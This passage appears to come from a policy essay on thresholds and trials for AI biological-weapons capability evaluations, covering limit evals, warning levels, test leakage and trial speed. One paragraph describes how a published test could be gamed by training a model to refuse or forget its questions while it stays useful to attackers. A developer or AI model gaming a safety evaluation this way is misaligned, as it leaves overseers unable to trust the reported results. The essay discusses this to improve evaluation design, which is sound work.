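The second criterion is sensible because a developer can adopt a safeguard that takes little money or effort as soon as the danger seems plausible, without arguing about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

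The fourth does the most to make a threshold usable. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, would pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, this test might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task of similar difficulty. A team can then design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills needed to pass the limit eval. A model that fails these easier tests is probably safe in this respect. If a model passes the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

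This is a good way to choose the measure, but it does not provide a cut-off. His tripwire for basic weapons refers to "a substantial chance of succeeding", which is as open to argument as "significantly". What counts as failing the hard test also matters. The 2025 laboratory trial was close to the kind of test he had in mind, and its unclear result would have looked reassuring unless someone had already decided that doubt should count against the model.

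Hard tests for experts will take longer to develop. Karnofsky mentions a precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which a US weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without classified information. A similar trial with AI could help show whether a model crosses a threshold such as CB-2, which Anthropic judged Mythos 5 had not crossed. But METR warns that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

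Developers could also add warning levels below their main thresholds. At present, a developer can conclude that a model is below a threshold by pointing to one step it cannot help with, but showing that the model has crossed the threshold would take evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon. Nobody can ethically test that path from start to finish. A warning level would depend on something the developer can measure, such as how long a step takes with AI or how often an expert has to correct the model, and reaching it would have its own consequence.

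In the 2025 trial, people succeeded at the cell task about six days earlier with AI. If a developer had promised beforehand to tighten its filters once AI saved five days on any core task, that result would have met the condition.

However, it would have been a poor condition. When a trial measures progress on several tasks in several ways, one measure will often show a gain by luck. Also, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, so this was not the main obstacle. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. A warning level based on the accuracy of that advice would have been more informative. Experts could check the advice from each new model in days, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that this is where later models improved.

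Warning levels would still need cut-offs, and a developer that dislikes a result could rewrite those cut-offs as easily as the main thresholds. The advantage of warning levels is that the disagreement would be about a number both sides can see.

### Leaked tests, slow trials and new dangers

If a developer publishes its test in advance, someone can train a model on it. On most benchmarks, this could raise the score. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer might prefer a low score and could train the model to refuse those questions or forget the answers. The model would still be just as useful to an attacker who asked something slightly different.

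Drug companies can publish an endpoint in advance because doing so doesn't change how the drug performs. An AI model could be trained to pass a published test, so developers would have to keep some details secret while still committing to their criteria in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes register plans privately and review them before the trial starts. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold the test questions. The public could still see the cut-off and what follows from each result.

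Laboratory trials are also slow. METR reports that four people worked on the 2025 trial for over a year, and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Money was a smaller problem, as the trial cost $1.9 million, less than it cost to produce one well-known set of biology questions. METR proposes running such trials every six months, or continuously if necessary, and using quicker tests for models released in between.

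That plan allows some months of extra risk if a trial later shows that a model needed stronger safeguards. This may be tolerable when the company runs the model on its own computers and can tighten the filters. It does not work when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back. The trial would then have to come before the release.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps with forecasts. They would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. The idea is reasonable, but there is little data to base the forecasts on yet. Of the nine public evaluations they list of AI help with harmful tasks, four do not give a sample size and only one released its data. The contrast between the computer tasks and the laboratory work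 also suggests that a forecast based on the wrong benchmarks could be very inaccurate.

A fixed test can also miss a danger its designers did not consider. The 2025 trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and tested only whether a novice could do the work by hand. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on tasks such as automating laboratory equipment and evading checks on DNA orders. A novice who can get a machine to do the work may not need the manual skills that most participants lacked.

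Some of this can go into the plan. In addition to the two groups with people, Vaccaro and colleagues would have the AI attempt the tasks alone to show whether it needs the novice at all. For dangers that nobody has thought of, the plan could include an exception like the FDA's for agreed trial designs. If evaluators found a serious new route to harm after the trial had begun, the safeguards would stay on even if the model met the original criterion. The evaluators would have to publish their reasons, and they could use the exception only to keep safeguards.
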